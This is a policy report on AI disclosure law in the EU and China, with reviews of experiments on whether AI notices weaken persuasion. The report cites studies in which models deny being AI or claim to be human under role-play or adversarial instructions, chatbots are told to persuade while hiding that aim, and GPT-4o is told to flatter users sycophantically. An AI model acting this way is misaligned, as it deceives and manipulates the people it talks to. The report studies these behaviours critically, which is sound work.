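A volunteer who posts AI text under a campaign's direction falls under the campaign's duties, but a supporter who posts it on their own initiative, in their spare time, has none. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would have extended the labelling duty to some of these supporters. heise online's *AI Transparency* reported that the duty would have applied once someone used social platforms to spread private content that could influence political opinion. The legal publisher Conventus Law described the draft's example, a deepfake of a local mayor that someone shares to criticise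 the mayor's policies. The final guidelines instead list deepfakes that people share on social media in a personal capacity among the uses the Act excludes.

The draft's legal argument was reasonable, since the Act exempts only "purely personal" activity and trying to sway strangers' votes is hardly purely personal. But the draft would also have exposed ordinary people to regulatory action for posting about politics. The final version avoids this, but it lets a campaign benefit from thousands of unlabelled posts by supporters as long as it doesn't organise them.

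### A private person who pastes an answer

A forum member who copies a chatbot's answer about heat pumps has no duty to disclose it, because they are using AI privately. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, use is no longer private when it brings regular economic benefit. A member who earns commission on the pumps they recommend could therefore become a deployer, even if they consider the forum a hobby.

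For everyone else, the law relies on the mark that the chatbot's provider put in the text. If the mark survives copying, the homeowner could run the reply through the provider's detection tool. They would first have to suspect that the member used AI, and until each tool can detect other companies' marks, they might also have to guess which company's model wrote the reply. The forum could check replies for all of its users, but Article 50 doesn't require it to. The largest platforms have a stronger reason to look for marks, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. A home-repair forum is far too small to have those duties.

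Excluding private individuals spares authorities from policing homework and birthday messages, and avoids forcing people to describe how they wrote something. But readers can't tell from a post whether its author is a professional, so they learn almost nothing from a missing label. It could mean that a person wrote the post, that an editor checked it, that the author was using AI privately, or that someone broke the law.

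### Who enforces Article 50

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a smaller role. According to the Commission, the office supervises systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. It would therefore handle a complaint about ChatGPT's own notice. A national authority would handle a complaint about the heating company's chatbot if a software firm built it on another company's model, and would normally handle the campaign's missing labels too.

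On 31 August 2026, the EU added ChatGPT to a list of digital services under greater legal scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The AI Office could already enforce Article 50 against OpenAI because the company makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two is the limit, so a heating company with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority, which is a clear improvement on SB 1001.

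Companies can make inspections easier by signing a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories have followed the code, and will ask other companies for more information. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the code generally requires several layers of machine-readable marking. The code doesn't cover identity notices, so chatbot providers have only the guidelines to go by.

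Two news searches found no case or fine under Article 50 in its first four months, though a national authority may have opened an investigation without announcing it. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September under other parts of the Act, concerning safety, security and copyright.

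It is too early to conclude much from this silence. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to mark their output. The guidelines would not formally apply until every language version was ready, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). National systems also differ. William Fry expects several sectoral regulators to share the work in Ireland, coordinated by a national AI office. Ropes & Gray warns that authorities may interpret Article 50 differently.

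### Whether models disclose when asked

A duty to disclose when asked is harder to check than a duty to display a notice, because the same model may answer truthfully in one conversation and claim to be human in the next. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

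The researchers wrote 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?" and "Is this interaction with a language model?" They paired each with 35 system prompts, the instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation begins. Five of the prompts asked for an ordinary assistant. The other 30 gave the model one of five human characters, in short and long versions, with increasing pressure to stay in character. Each combination was run ten times, for 7,000 text conversations per model. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Hume's EVI, and open models from Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. They also tested GPT-4o and EVI by voice, with the questions read in six synthetic voices, for 42,000 test cases.

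Another copy of GPT-4o sorted the answers into clear disclosures, ambiguous replies and claims to be human. Only clear disclosures counted as successes. Two of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and disagreed with the grader on two, both disclosures it had missed.

| Instructions to the model | Example | Disclosure in text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary assistant | Be a helpful assistant | Close to 100% for most models, much lower for EVI |
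| Role-play | Be Jane, a woman of 20 | Under 50% for most models |
| Immersive role-play | Be Jane and never break character | Lower again |
| Adversarial | Be Jane and never say you are an AI | Below 1.5% for every model |

The role-play result is the most worrying because nobody had told the models to hide anything. A company could unintentionally cause its helpdesk chatbot to deny being an AI by giving it a name and a personality. Gausen and colleagues quote a reply in which a model playing Marcus described itself as "just a regular guy". Longer character descriptions lowered disclosure further, perhaps partly because they told the model to answer survey questions as an average member of the public would, which is close to an instruction to pass as human.

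GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in speech than in text, while for EVI the difference between the two varied with the instructions. The researchers also tried adding the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the start of the system prompt. This increased GPT-4o's disclosure rate under every type of instruction in voice, but in text only when the model was playing an ordinary assistant. EVI's disclosure rate rose in text and hardly changed in voice. Under adversarial instructions, disclosure stayed below 25% and was often zero.

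In the pooled rates, an evasive answer and an outright lie count as the same failure, so a rate below 1.5% doesn't mean that the models claimed to be human in all the other cases. Each conversation consisted of one question in English, whereas a real user might keep asking. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

### Making disclosure a property of the model

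Gausen and colleagues propose that developers build disclosure into the model itself, so that it always answers clearly when asked directly whether it is an AI. This disclosure would be available in every deployment, including on websites where the deployer leaves off a notice and in phone calls, where there is no screen to show one.

Their rule depends on the type of question. The model must disclose that it is an AI if someone asks "Are you human?", and it must step out of a story if the user wants to check that it is still an AI. It may stay in character if someone asks "Are you my girlfriend?" or "What was your childhood like?" This lets people enjoy role-play without constant interruptions. But a lonely user who asks about a chatbot's childhood may sincerely believe it had one. The European Commission's rule is better on this point because it requires disclosure whenever a person is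 likely to be confused.

Developers could train models to disclose by rewarding honest answers, giving them a written principle to follow, or having them practise resisting instructions to lie. They could also add a filter that recognises questions about identity and blocks evasive replies. The researchers considered a universal safe phrase, such as "AI alert", but rejected it because people would have to know the phrase, it would serve non-English speakers poorly, and attackers would know exactly which response to remove.

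The proposal can't protect people who never think to ask whether they are talking to an AI. Gausen and colleagues mention kidnapping scams in which criminals imitate a relative's voice, and a frightened parent is unlikely to ask. The researchers also say that deployers could not remove this kind of disclosure on their own, but a one-line instruction defeated disclosure in every text model they tested, so this is still mostly a goal. A determined fraudster could also retrain an open model or remove its filter.

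### Using the tests as audits

Authorities could use tests like these to check chatbots that are open to the public. An inspector could ask the heating company's chatbot 20 questions ten times each without the company's cooperation. If the chatbot disclosed in all 200 conversations, the inspector could be about 95% confident that it fails to disclose in less than 1.5% of conversations. (The usual rule of thumb for this limit is three divided by the number of trials.) The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated questions to one chatbot are not entirely independent, so the true uncertainty would be somewhat greater.

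The published results don't by themselves show that any company broke the law, because Article 50(1) applies to finished AI systems, and Gausen and colleagues mostly tested models under instructions they had written. The most useful audit might target services that let businesses build their own chatbots. An inspector could open an account, instruct the chatbot to pose as a human and see whether the service allows it. If it does, the provider would struggle to argue that it designed the system to keep people informed. Fixing one such service could also correct the chatbots of thousands of shops.

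Authorities would have to decide how reliably a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI. The European Commission expects it to do so whenever someone asks, but no language model is likely to do this every time, and fines must be proportionate. A company could also challenge a fine by arguing that the duty to answer appears only in the guidelines. An authority would have a stronger case against a company whose chatbot regularly claims to be human, especially if the chatbot's AI notice is small, because users who believe the claim have not really been informed that they are talking to an AI.

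The tests would first have to cover the EU's other languages and longer conversations. Inspectors should also keep some questions secret, or developers could train their models to pass the 20 that Gausen and colleagues published. The European Commission may be able to examine the companies that develop the models more deeply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them since 2 August. It could use those evaluations to test how easily an operator's instructions override disclosure, even where Article 50 doesn't bind the model's developer directly.

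An audit can only test a system the inspector knows about. A covert bot on a forum has to attract suspicion before anyone questions it, and its operator can step in to answer. The tests don't work at all on a person who pastes in a chatbot's advice, because that person can truthfully say they are human.

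## China's labelling duties for platforms and users

China requires people who post AI-generated text online to declare it, and requires platforms to look for AI text that users don't declare. These duties come from the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with three other government bodies in March 2025. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Unlike California's bot law and Article 50 of the EU AI Act, they cover people who post AI text in their spare time, such as a forum member who pastes in a chatbot's advice on heat pumps.

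### What the Measures require

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) place separate duties on the company that generates the content, the platform that carries it and the person who posts it. AGORA, a database of AI laws, provides an unofficial English translation.

The company that runs the chatbot must add two labels. The explicit label must be clearly visible or audible to users. For text, it can go at the beginning, middle or end, or beside the text in the chat window. A compulsory technical standard, which Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates in full, requires text labels to mention AI and indicate that the content is generated or synthesised. The implicit label is a machine-readable mark in the file's metadata that contains the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.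 The Measures encourage companies to add a watermark as well but don't require one.

The platform must check uploads and attach its own visible label, which depends on what it finds.

| What the platform finds | What its label tells readers |
| --- | --- |
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | This is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI content | This might be AI-generated |
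| Neither, but a visible AI label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that this is AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform also adds its own name or code to the metadata, so that investigators can trace the content from site to site. The platform must also give users a labelling tool and remind them to declare AI content.

Users must declare AI content whenever they publish it on such a platform. The Measures lack Article 50's exceptions for private individuals and for text that a human has reviewed. They also set no minimum amount of AI involvement, so someone who asks a chatbot to fix the commas in their own post can't tell from the Measures whether to declare it.

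Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. But a chatbot's provider may give a user output without a visible label if the user asks for it and the service agreement makes clear that the user then has the duty to label. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The Measures leave penalties to other laws.

### One comment, from the chatbot to the forum

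Suppose the homeowner's question about heat pumps appears on a Chinese forum, and a member puts it to a chatbot, which shows a small notice beneath its answer. The company may put the notice beside the text rather than in it, so a member who copies only the advice will not copy the notice.

The Measures address part of this problem. A company that lets users download, reproduce or export AI content must ensure that the files contain a visible label, so a "copy" button might have to add a line such as "AI-generated" to the text. It isn't clear that a few sentences on a clipboard count as a file. Even if they do, the member can easily delete the line. The Measures prohibit "maliciously" deleting labels but don't define the word, so a member who removed the line because it looked untidy could argue that the deletion wasn't malicious.

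Copying also destroys the metadata, which the Measures define as information embedded in a file's header. A comment box receives only characters. A platform can confidently label a photograph or video whose file carries metadata, but the metadata check, the most reliable of the platform's three, never works on a pasted comment.

Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material* reports that WeChat told users they must label their AI content themselves, which depends on their honesty. If a user does so, readers see the comment labelled as possibly AI-generated, even though the user knows that it is.

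If the member says nothing, the platform can search the comment for a label the member forgot to delete, or run an AI-text detector, which estimates from the wording alone whether a model wrote it. It can also examine the account's behaviour, but someone who pastes in two answers a week looks much like other helpful members. A comment that passes these checks appears as ordinary advice from a person. The provider's six-month log might help an investigator, but the Measures require that log only when a user asked for unlabelled output, not when they copied a labelled answer.

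### Enforcement since September 2025

Chinese regulators have published far more enforcement figures than California or the EU. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes action in late 2025 over missing visible and hidden labels, including a special campaign in Shanghai. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) reports that the first major action came in February 2026. Platforms penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. TechNode (2026) lists fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and invented incidents among the violations, so many of these posts would have been objectionable even with a label.

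On 28 April, Reuters reported, the CAC ordered three ByteDance services that generate content (the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI) to comply with the labelling rules. The CAC said it had penalised those responsible but gave no details. According to TechNode, it relied on the Cybersecurity Law and earlier rules on generative AI as well as the labelling rules. Such orders are probably more useful than removing individual posts, because a platform can't detect a label that the generating company never added.

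Short videos have received most of the attention since then. In March, the CAC told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools. Yicai Global (2026) reported on 12 May that the CAC had penalised more than 68,000 accounts and taken down more than 520,000 videos since January. The OECD database entry *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives a higher number of accounts for about the same period, but its summary is marked as AI-generated, and the two figures may describe different actions.

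From 14 June, short-video platforms made uploaders choose a label before posting and refused to distribute videos without a proper one, as Zhang Xiaowen (2026) describes in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, a commentary on a state-run website. "Contains AI-generated content" is one of six choices. The change is clever because uploaders can no longer forget to declare AI content, and anyone hiding it has to pick a false label. A forum could build the same question into its comment box, though this would not stop people who are willing to lie.

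The videos campaign also shows why the official totals are hard to interpret. Xinhua's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026) reports that in about two months, platforms removed 241,000 videos, acted against 21,000 accounts and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times. But the labels include ones for fiction, and the announcement gives no separate figures for AI. Its examples are all human dramas that their makers passed off as real, such as a courier who delivers meals with a child in tow. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives larger figures of 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, but that campaign also covered violent material, impersonation and harm to minors.

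None of these announcements describes a penalty for someone who pasted harmless advice from a chatbot. Two court cases are closer to that situation. In March 2026, a Beijing court ruled against a user who had made AI videos falsely claiming that a dead livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol to work. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that the host's agency won an apology and compensation, and that the missing AI label counted against the user. But the agency sued over damage to its reputation, and the claims would have been false even with a label.

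The other case involved text. The makers of a tool that wrote product recommendations with invented customer experiences had to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to the Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026). The platform sued the toolmaker rather than the people who posted the recommendations. One lawsuit could therefore affect thousands of people who posted AI text, but only because they all used a tool built to write such posts. A general-purpose chatbot has too many legitimate uses for this approach to work against it.

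### Labelled items and actual compliance

Official figures put the number of labelled items in the hundreds of billions. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reported that, four months after the Measures took effect, the main AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items and leading social media platforms more than 220 million. On 1 September 2026, Beijing's regulator said 68 companies in the city had labelled 597 billion items at generation and more than 800 million during distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026).

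In both sets of figures, companies labelled roughly 700 items at generation for each one that platforms labelled. This ratio doesn't show how many posts broke the rules, because people never publish most of what they ask a chatbot to write, and regulators haven't published the number of AI posts without a label. The count at generation mostly shows that companies have automated their labels, which is the easiest part of the system to get right.

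*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of social media labels under EU law, notes that little systematic evidence exists anywhere on how platforms apply AI labels. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a review of the system after ten months, finds that China's rules go further on paper than European law or American companies' voluntary commitments, but that detection is unreliable and tools for removing labels are thriving. Nobody appears to have published an independent estimate of the share of AI comments on Chinese platforms that carry a label.

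Xinhua also reports two encouraging findings from a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40%, and in one investigation into AI-made fake news, the time needed to trace responsibility fell from an average of 72 hours to 12. The article doesn't explain how the team measured scepticism, and more scepticism isn't clearly good if people also start to doubt true posts. Faster tracing is plausible where metadata survives, but the evidence for it here is a single case.

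The same article describes an open trade in removing labels. Basic tools cost 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services cost thousands. Sellers strip out metadata, convert files repeatedly and repost them across platforms, because a platform with weaker detection may miss what another one caught. Their customers' willingness to pay suggests that labels on images and videos are at least a nuisance to them, though people who post text don't need to pay for removal.

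### Wrong labels and real names

A platform that must label suspected AI content will sometimes mistake human writing for AI text. This happened to a user called Tang in the court records, who posted about 200 words advising people to learn to drive during their holidays, before they started work and had little time for it. The platform decided that the post was undeclared AI text, hid it and banned Tang for a day. Tang appealed to the platform without success, then sued.

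The Beijing Internet Court published the case on 10 September 2025, and China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing* translates the court's summary. The court accepted that the platform could require labels and use an algorithm to look for AI text. It also held that a user should normally offer some evidence, such as a draft, of having written a post. But Tang had typed the text straight into the site, as people usually do with comments, and had no draft. The platform therefore had to justify its decision, and it couldn't adequately explain how the algorithm had reached its result. Its human reviewers had looked for strongly human emotion, a standard the court found unscientific. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation.

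This is a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, and other countries could copy it. But going to court is an expensive way to correct a one-day ban, and few people would do it over advice about driving lessons. The Measures themselves create no procedure for appealing against a "suspected AI" label. Regulators punish platforms for the AI content they miss, while platforms risk little by wrongly accusing a user unless the user sues, so they have good reason to accuse too many people. If they do, readers will learn to ignore the label.

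The system also depends on real-name registration. China's Cybersecurity Law has long required platforms to verify the identity of people who post, and an earlier regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), requires the same of services that generate AI content. Verification makes account penalties much more effective, because on a forum that asks only for an email address, a member who loses an account for pasting in AI text can open another within minutes. A country that copied China's duty to declare AI content but not its identity checks would have a considerably weaker rule.

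But using real names to keep labels honest takes away users' anonymity, which is a serious loss. China already has the identity checks that EFF feared bot disclosure laws would bring. The reference number in a file's metadata can help investigators trace a fraudster's fake video, but it could also help them trace a satirical picture of an official. Text loses its reference number when it is pasted into a forum, but the account that posts it is still linked to a verified name. Proof of personhood is meant to avoid that exposure by checking that a human is behind an account without necessarily revealing who.

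## Experiments on whether a notice weakens an AI's influence

Many supporters of disclosure rules hope that people will be harder to sway once they know they are dealing with a machine. Researchers test this by giving all participants the same chatbot or AI-written text and varying only what they say about it. In most of these experiments, a plain statement that an AI was involved made no detectable difference to what people came to believe. Telling people what the AI was trying to achieve has sometimes made a large difference.

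### One chatbot and three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the most direct test at the end of July 2026, in the week before Article 50 began to apply. They assigned each of 1,500 British participants one of 60 policy proposals and measured support for it on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, presented as outreach from a campaign for the policy, and rated the proposal again.

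The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers instructed it to persuade people with facts, studies and expert opinion, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. It couldn't adapt to the notices because it received no information about which one a participant had seen.

One group saw no notice. Another saw an identity notice, which began with a card saying that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. They had to leave the card on screen for at least ten seconds, and then banners appeared above and below the chat. The remaining participants saw the same card with the intent disclosure added, which quoted the chatbot's instructions and included the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

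Support for the proposals rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw the identity notice. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the intent disclosure.

The researchers decided in advance to treat the identity notice as practically equivalent to no notice if they could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, which is about 0.15 standard deviations in their pilot data. After adjusting for the issue and people's starting views, they estimated the notice's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies within the 3.7-point bounds, so the result met their criterion for equivalence.

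The bound was fairly generous, since even a notice that cut the chatbot's influence by a quarter, or about three points, would have fallen within it. But the interval is much narrower and allows for a reduction of only about two points, or a sixth of the chatbot's effect. The identity notice may have reduced the chatbot's influence slightly, but it clearly didn't offer much protection.

Nearly all participants who saw the identity notice recalled it, so they hadn't overlooked it. Fewer people, 79.1%, recalled the intent disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that this disclosure cut persuasion by about 6.8 points across the whole group and, in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, by 8.6 points among people who took it in.

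The intent disclosure seems to have worked by making people argue back. In that group, 15.5% of participants wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced" during the chat, about twice the share in the other groups. The group also reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments more often and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but was not significantly angrier. Its members stayed in the conversation and wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice.

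The paper lists several limits. The experiment tested a single model with one fact-heavy style of persuasion, on issues chosen because an earlier chatbot had changed opinions on them. Participants had to stay for two rounds, whereas a voter can close the window, so the experiment can't show whether a notice stops people from engaging at all. The effect may also fade once people have seen many such cards.

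The intent disclosure also included both the goal and the instruction to conceal it, so nobody knows which part mattered. The instruction to conceal may have put people off more than the goal itself. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would surely delete that line first, and the disclosure might then have less effect than it did in the experiment.

### The case for intent disclosure

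Rauchfleisch and Jungherr base their case on the theory that people resist persuasion more when they recognise that someone is trying to influence them. A notice therefore helps if it reveals an attempt they would otherwise have missed. A customer in the heating company's chat window can probably tell that the assistant is a machine, but not that the company has instructed it to sell one particular pump.

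The EU already applies similar reasoning to political advertising. Its rules require advertisers to identify political adverts, name the sponsor and, if they used personal data for targeting, explain how they chose the recipients. The rules don't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would extend the same approach to them, in addition to the identity notice.

Evidence from the United States also suggests that specific information about an AI's slant can weaken its influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one such belief with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which tried to correct the belief.

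Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data favoured sources from the political party they opposed. This warning reduced the correction by 23%, and a stronger version with a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman and a politician from that party reduced it by 28%. A vaguer message, that models can have biases which AI companies try to fix, had significantly less effect than either. As in the British study, people who received the strongest warning became more argumentative.

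The results were less encouraging in a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to push them.

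The researchers told another group beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked each of those products "Sponsored". This is close to an intent disclosure, yet 55.5% of the group still chose a sponsored book. That was 5.7 points lower than without the notice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the notice could have reduced the figure by as much as 12 points or raised it slightly, so a modest benefit is quite possible. Even a 12-point reduction would have left the chatbot more than twice as effective as the search page.

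The two results may differ because the shoppers had less reason to resist. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others, and a reader who enjoys a promoted novel has lost nothing. The notice also left out the chatbot's actual instructions. A buyer choosing an expensive heat pump might react more like a voter, but nobody has tested that.

A more basic objection is that an intent disclosure can make people less willing to accept accurate information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked the 12,681 factual claims their chatbot made with an automated procedure, which rated 95.7% of them as accurate. The disclosure may therefore have stopped some people from updating their views on good evidence. It also made participants think worse of the campaign and support stronger penalties against it. A health agency that used a chatbot to promote vaccination might face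 the same reaction.

In an experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison warned Democrats that an AI model favoured Republican sources, and warned Republicans that the same model favoured Democratic ones. At least one of those warnings must have been misleading, but the model became less persuasive to both groups. A notice can evidently weaken an AI's influence without giving people a more accurate picture of it.

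The strongest argument for intent disclosure is therefore that people should know who is speaking and why. They are entitled to discount a seller's advice, even when it is sound, and they can't do so if the seller hides its interest. Disclosure also improves people's judgement only if they discount bad arguments more than good ones, which none of these experiments measured. A follow-up could test this by having the chatbot make both true and false claims and checking which ones people stop believing after they see its instructions.

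### Lower trust without less influence

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested notices on sycophantic AI, meaning models that tend to agree with users and praise them even when they are wrong. Earlier experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people became less willing to repair a conflict with someone after discussing it with a sycophantic chatbot. The chatbot's replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

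Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 2,610 people who had experienced a dispute, for example over excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each person discussed their dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. The researchers varied only the banner above the chat. The table gives the effect of each banner compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

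| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It is AI and may validate you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same warning, plus harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Only the two reductions in trust were statistically significant. The stronger warnings also made people rate the chatbot as less objective and say they were less likely to use it again. The plain identity notice had no detectable effect on any measure. People could therefore think less of the chatbot and still accept its judgment that they had done nothing wrong.

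This gap between perception and influence can mislead a regulator who evaluates a disclosure rule with a survey. Users would say that a warning had made them more cautious, even if it had not improved their decisions. Salvi and colleagues found a similar pattern among their shoppers. The notice roughly doubled people's accuracy at identifying the promoted books, from 17.9% to 35.1%, without significantly changing what they chose.

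However, the evidence for the gap is weaker than the title of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper suggests. They planned to conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The plain notice and the harshest warning met that standard for willingness to repair the conflict. But the confidence intervals for the two stronger warnings include a reduction of about 0.2 in how right people felt. The effects on trust were also small, and the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity is barely larger than the 0.09 fall in how right people felt. A larger study might find that warnings slightly weaken both.

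The experiment also had no group that talked to a chatbot without the flattering instructions, so it can't show how much the flattery harmed these participants or how much of that harm a warning might have offset.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why a chatbot might still influence people who have come to trust it less. People who saw the warnings felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot, and flattery may work through those feelings. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that they are being flattered themselves. Finally, a warning may make users feel they understand the system, which can make them rely on it more.

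The contrast with the British experiment suggests a further explanation. People who learn that a chatbot is meant to change their mind can resist by defending the opinion they already have, but people flattered by a chatbot already agree with it and would have to argue against themselves to resist. If so, intent disclosure would work better against a campaign or a seller than against a companion chatbot that tells a user they were right to stop speaking to their sister.

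In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 participants wrote about social issues, some with an AI tool that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. The tool's users shifted their attitudes in the direction of the slant, and by more than people who read the suggestions as ordinary text. Warning users about the slant, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. People who post AI-assisted text under their own name may therefore come to believe what the model suggested, even if they knew it was biased.

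Warnings have worked better when people could act on them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran experiments in which people made medical decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some participants learned how often the AI was wrong, and others learned the equivalent figure for how often it was right. Those who learned the error rate were less likely to follow incorrect recommendations. Participants could look for mistakes in the case in front of them, which is much easier than correcting for flattery. On a home-repair forum, a label advising readers to check the radiator sizes might be more useful than one that only identifies the author as an AI.

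### Whether people already knew

Nearly all the participants in the British experiment knew that they were talking to a chatbot even without a notice, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest this as a reason the notice failed. An identity notice might still work where readers would otherwise assume that a person was writing.

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because their participants, too, almost certainly knew they were using a chatbot. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test. In 2024, the researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert, or to nobody.

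Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label therefore gave many readers new information, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labelled messages were 0.11 points more persuasive than the unlabelled ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have removed only about a fifth of the messages' effect.

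Gallegos and colleagues argue that a labelling law should be tested by comparing labelled messages with unlabelled ones, because human writing would normally carry no label. That comparison is reasonable for an anonymous leaflet or web page. But a chatbot reply pasted by a forum member appears under a person's name, so it is more like the messages attributed to a human expert.

The AI label reduced persuasion by 1.04 points relative to the human label, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded people who disbelieved the label, the reduction grew to 1.82 points, with an interval from a reduction of 3.74 to an increase of 0.10. Disclosing that an AI wrote a message could therefore make it noticeably less persuasive when readers would otherwise have credited a human, but the study was too small to tell.

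The study's messages also gave readers little reason to discount them when they were labeled as AI-written. The researchers had corrected the factual errors and chosen policies on which few people have firm views. They also described the AI as an expert, whereas a forum's label would only identify the text as AI-generated, which readers might trust less.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested the same question in conversation. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, then discussed it for two rounds with GPT-4o, which argued against it. Some were told they were talking to an AI, while others were told only that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about ten points for conspiracy theories and five for other beliefs, with no significant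 difference between the two groups.

In their closing comments, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly referred to the expert as human and 21% suspected an AI. The others wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, a measure of how well the data support one statistical model over another, of more than 500,000 in favour of a model that ignores the speaker's identity. The rival model included the chatbot's tone and every interaction between the variables as well as the speaker's identity. The figure therefore counts against all these possible effects together, and the evidence against an effect of identity alone must be weaker.

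In the expert group, 47.5% of people dropped out, compared with 42.7% in the AI group. The result held even when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

A newer experiment had the opposite result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied a final sample of 554 people in the United States and Britain with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Some of them debated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by about seven points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by almost 13 points when the researchers introduced it as a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker.

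Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI to do better because they thought people would lose less face by conceding a point to a machine. Instead, participants found it less neutral than the supposed human and more threatening to their freedom to decide. The researchers suggest that people rely more on who is speaking when their own health is at stake, and that people have become warier of AI since the earlier study.

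However, part of the six-point difference could come from exclusions in the human group. The researchers removed 87 people, roughly a third of that group, for doubting that they were talking to a human. Those people may have been harder to persuade in general, and people like them stayed in the AI group. The excluded people had similar starting beliefs, ages and education to the rest of the human group, but the researchers couldn't compare how suspicious or stubborn they were.

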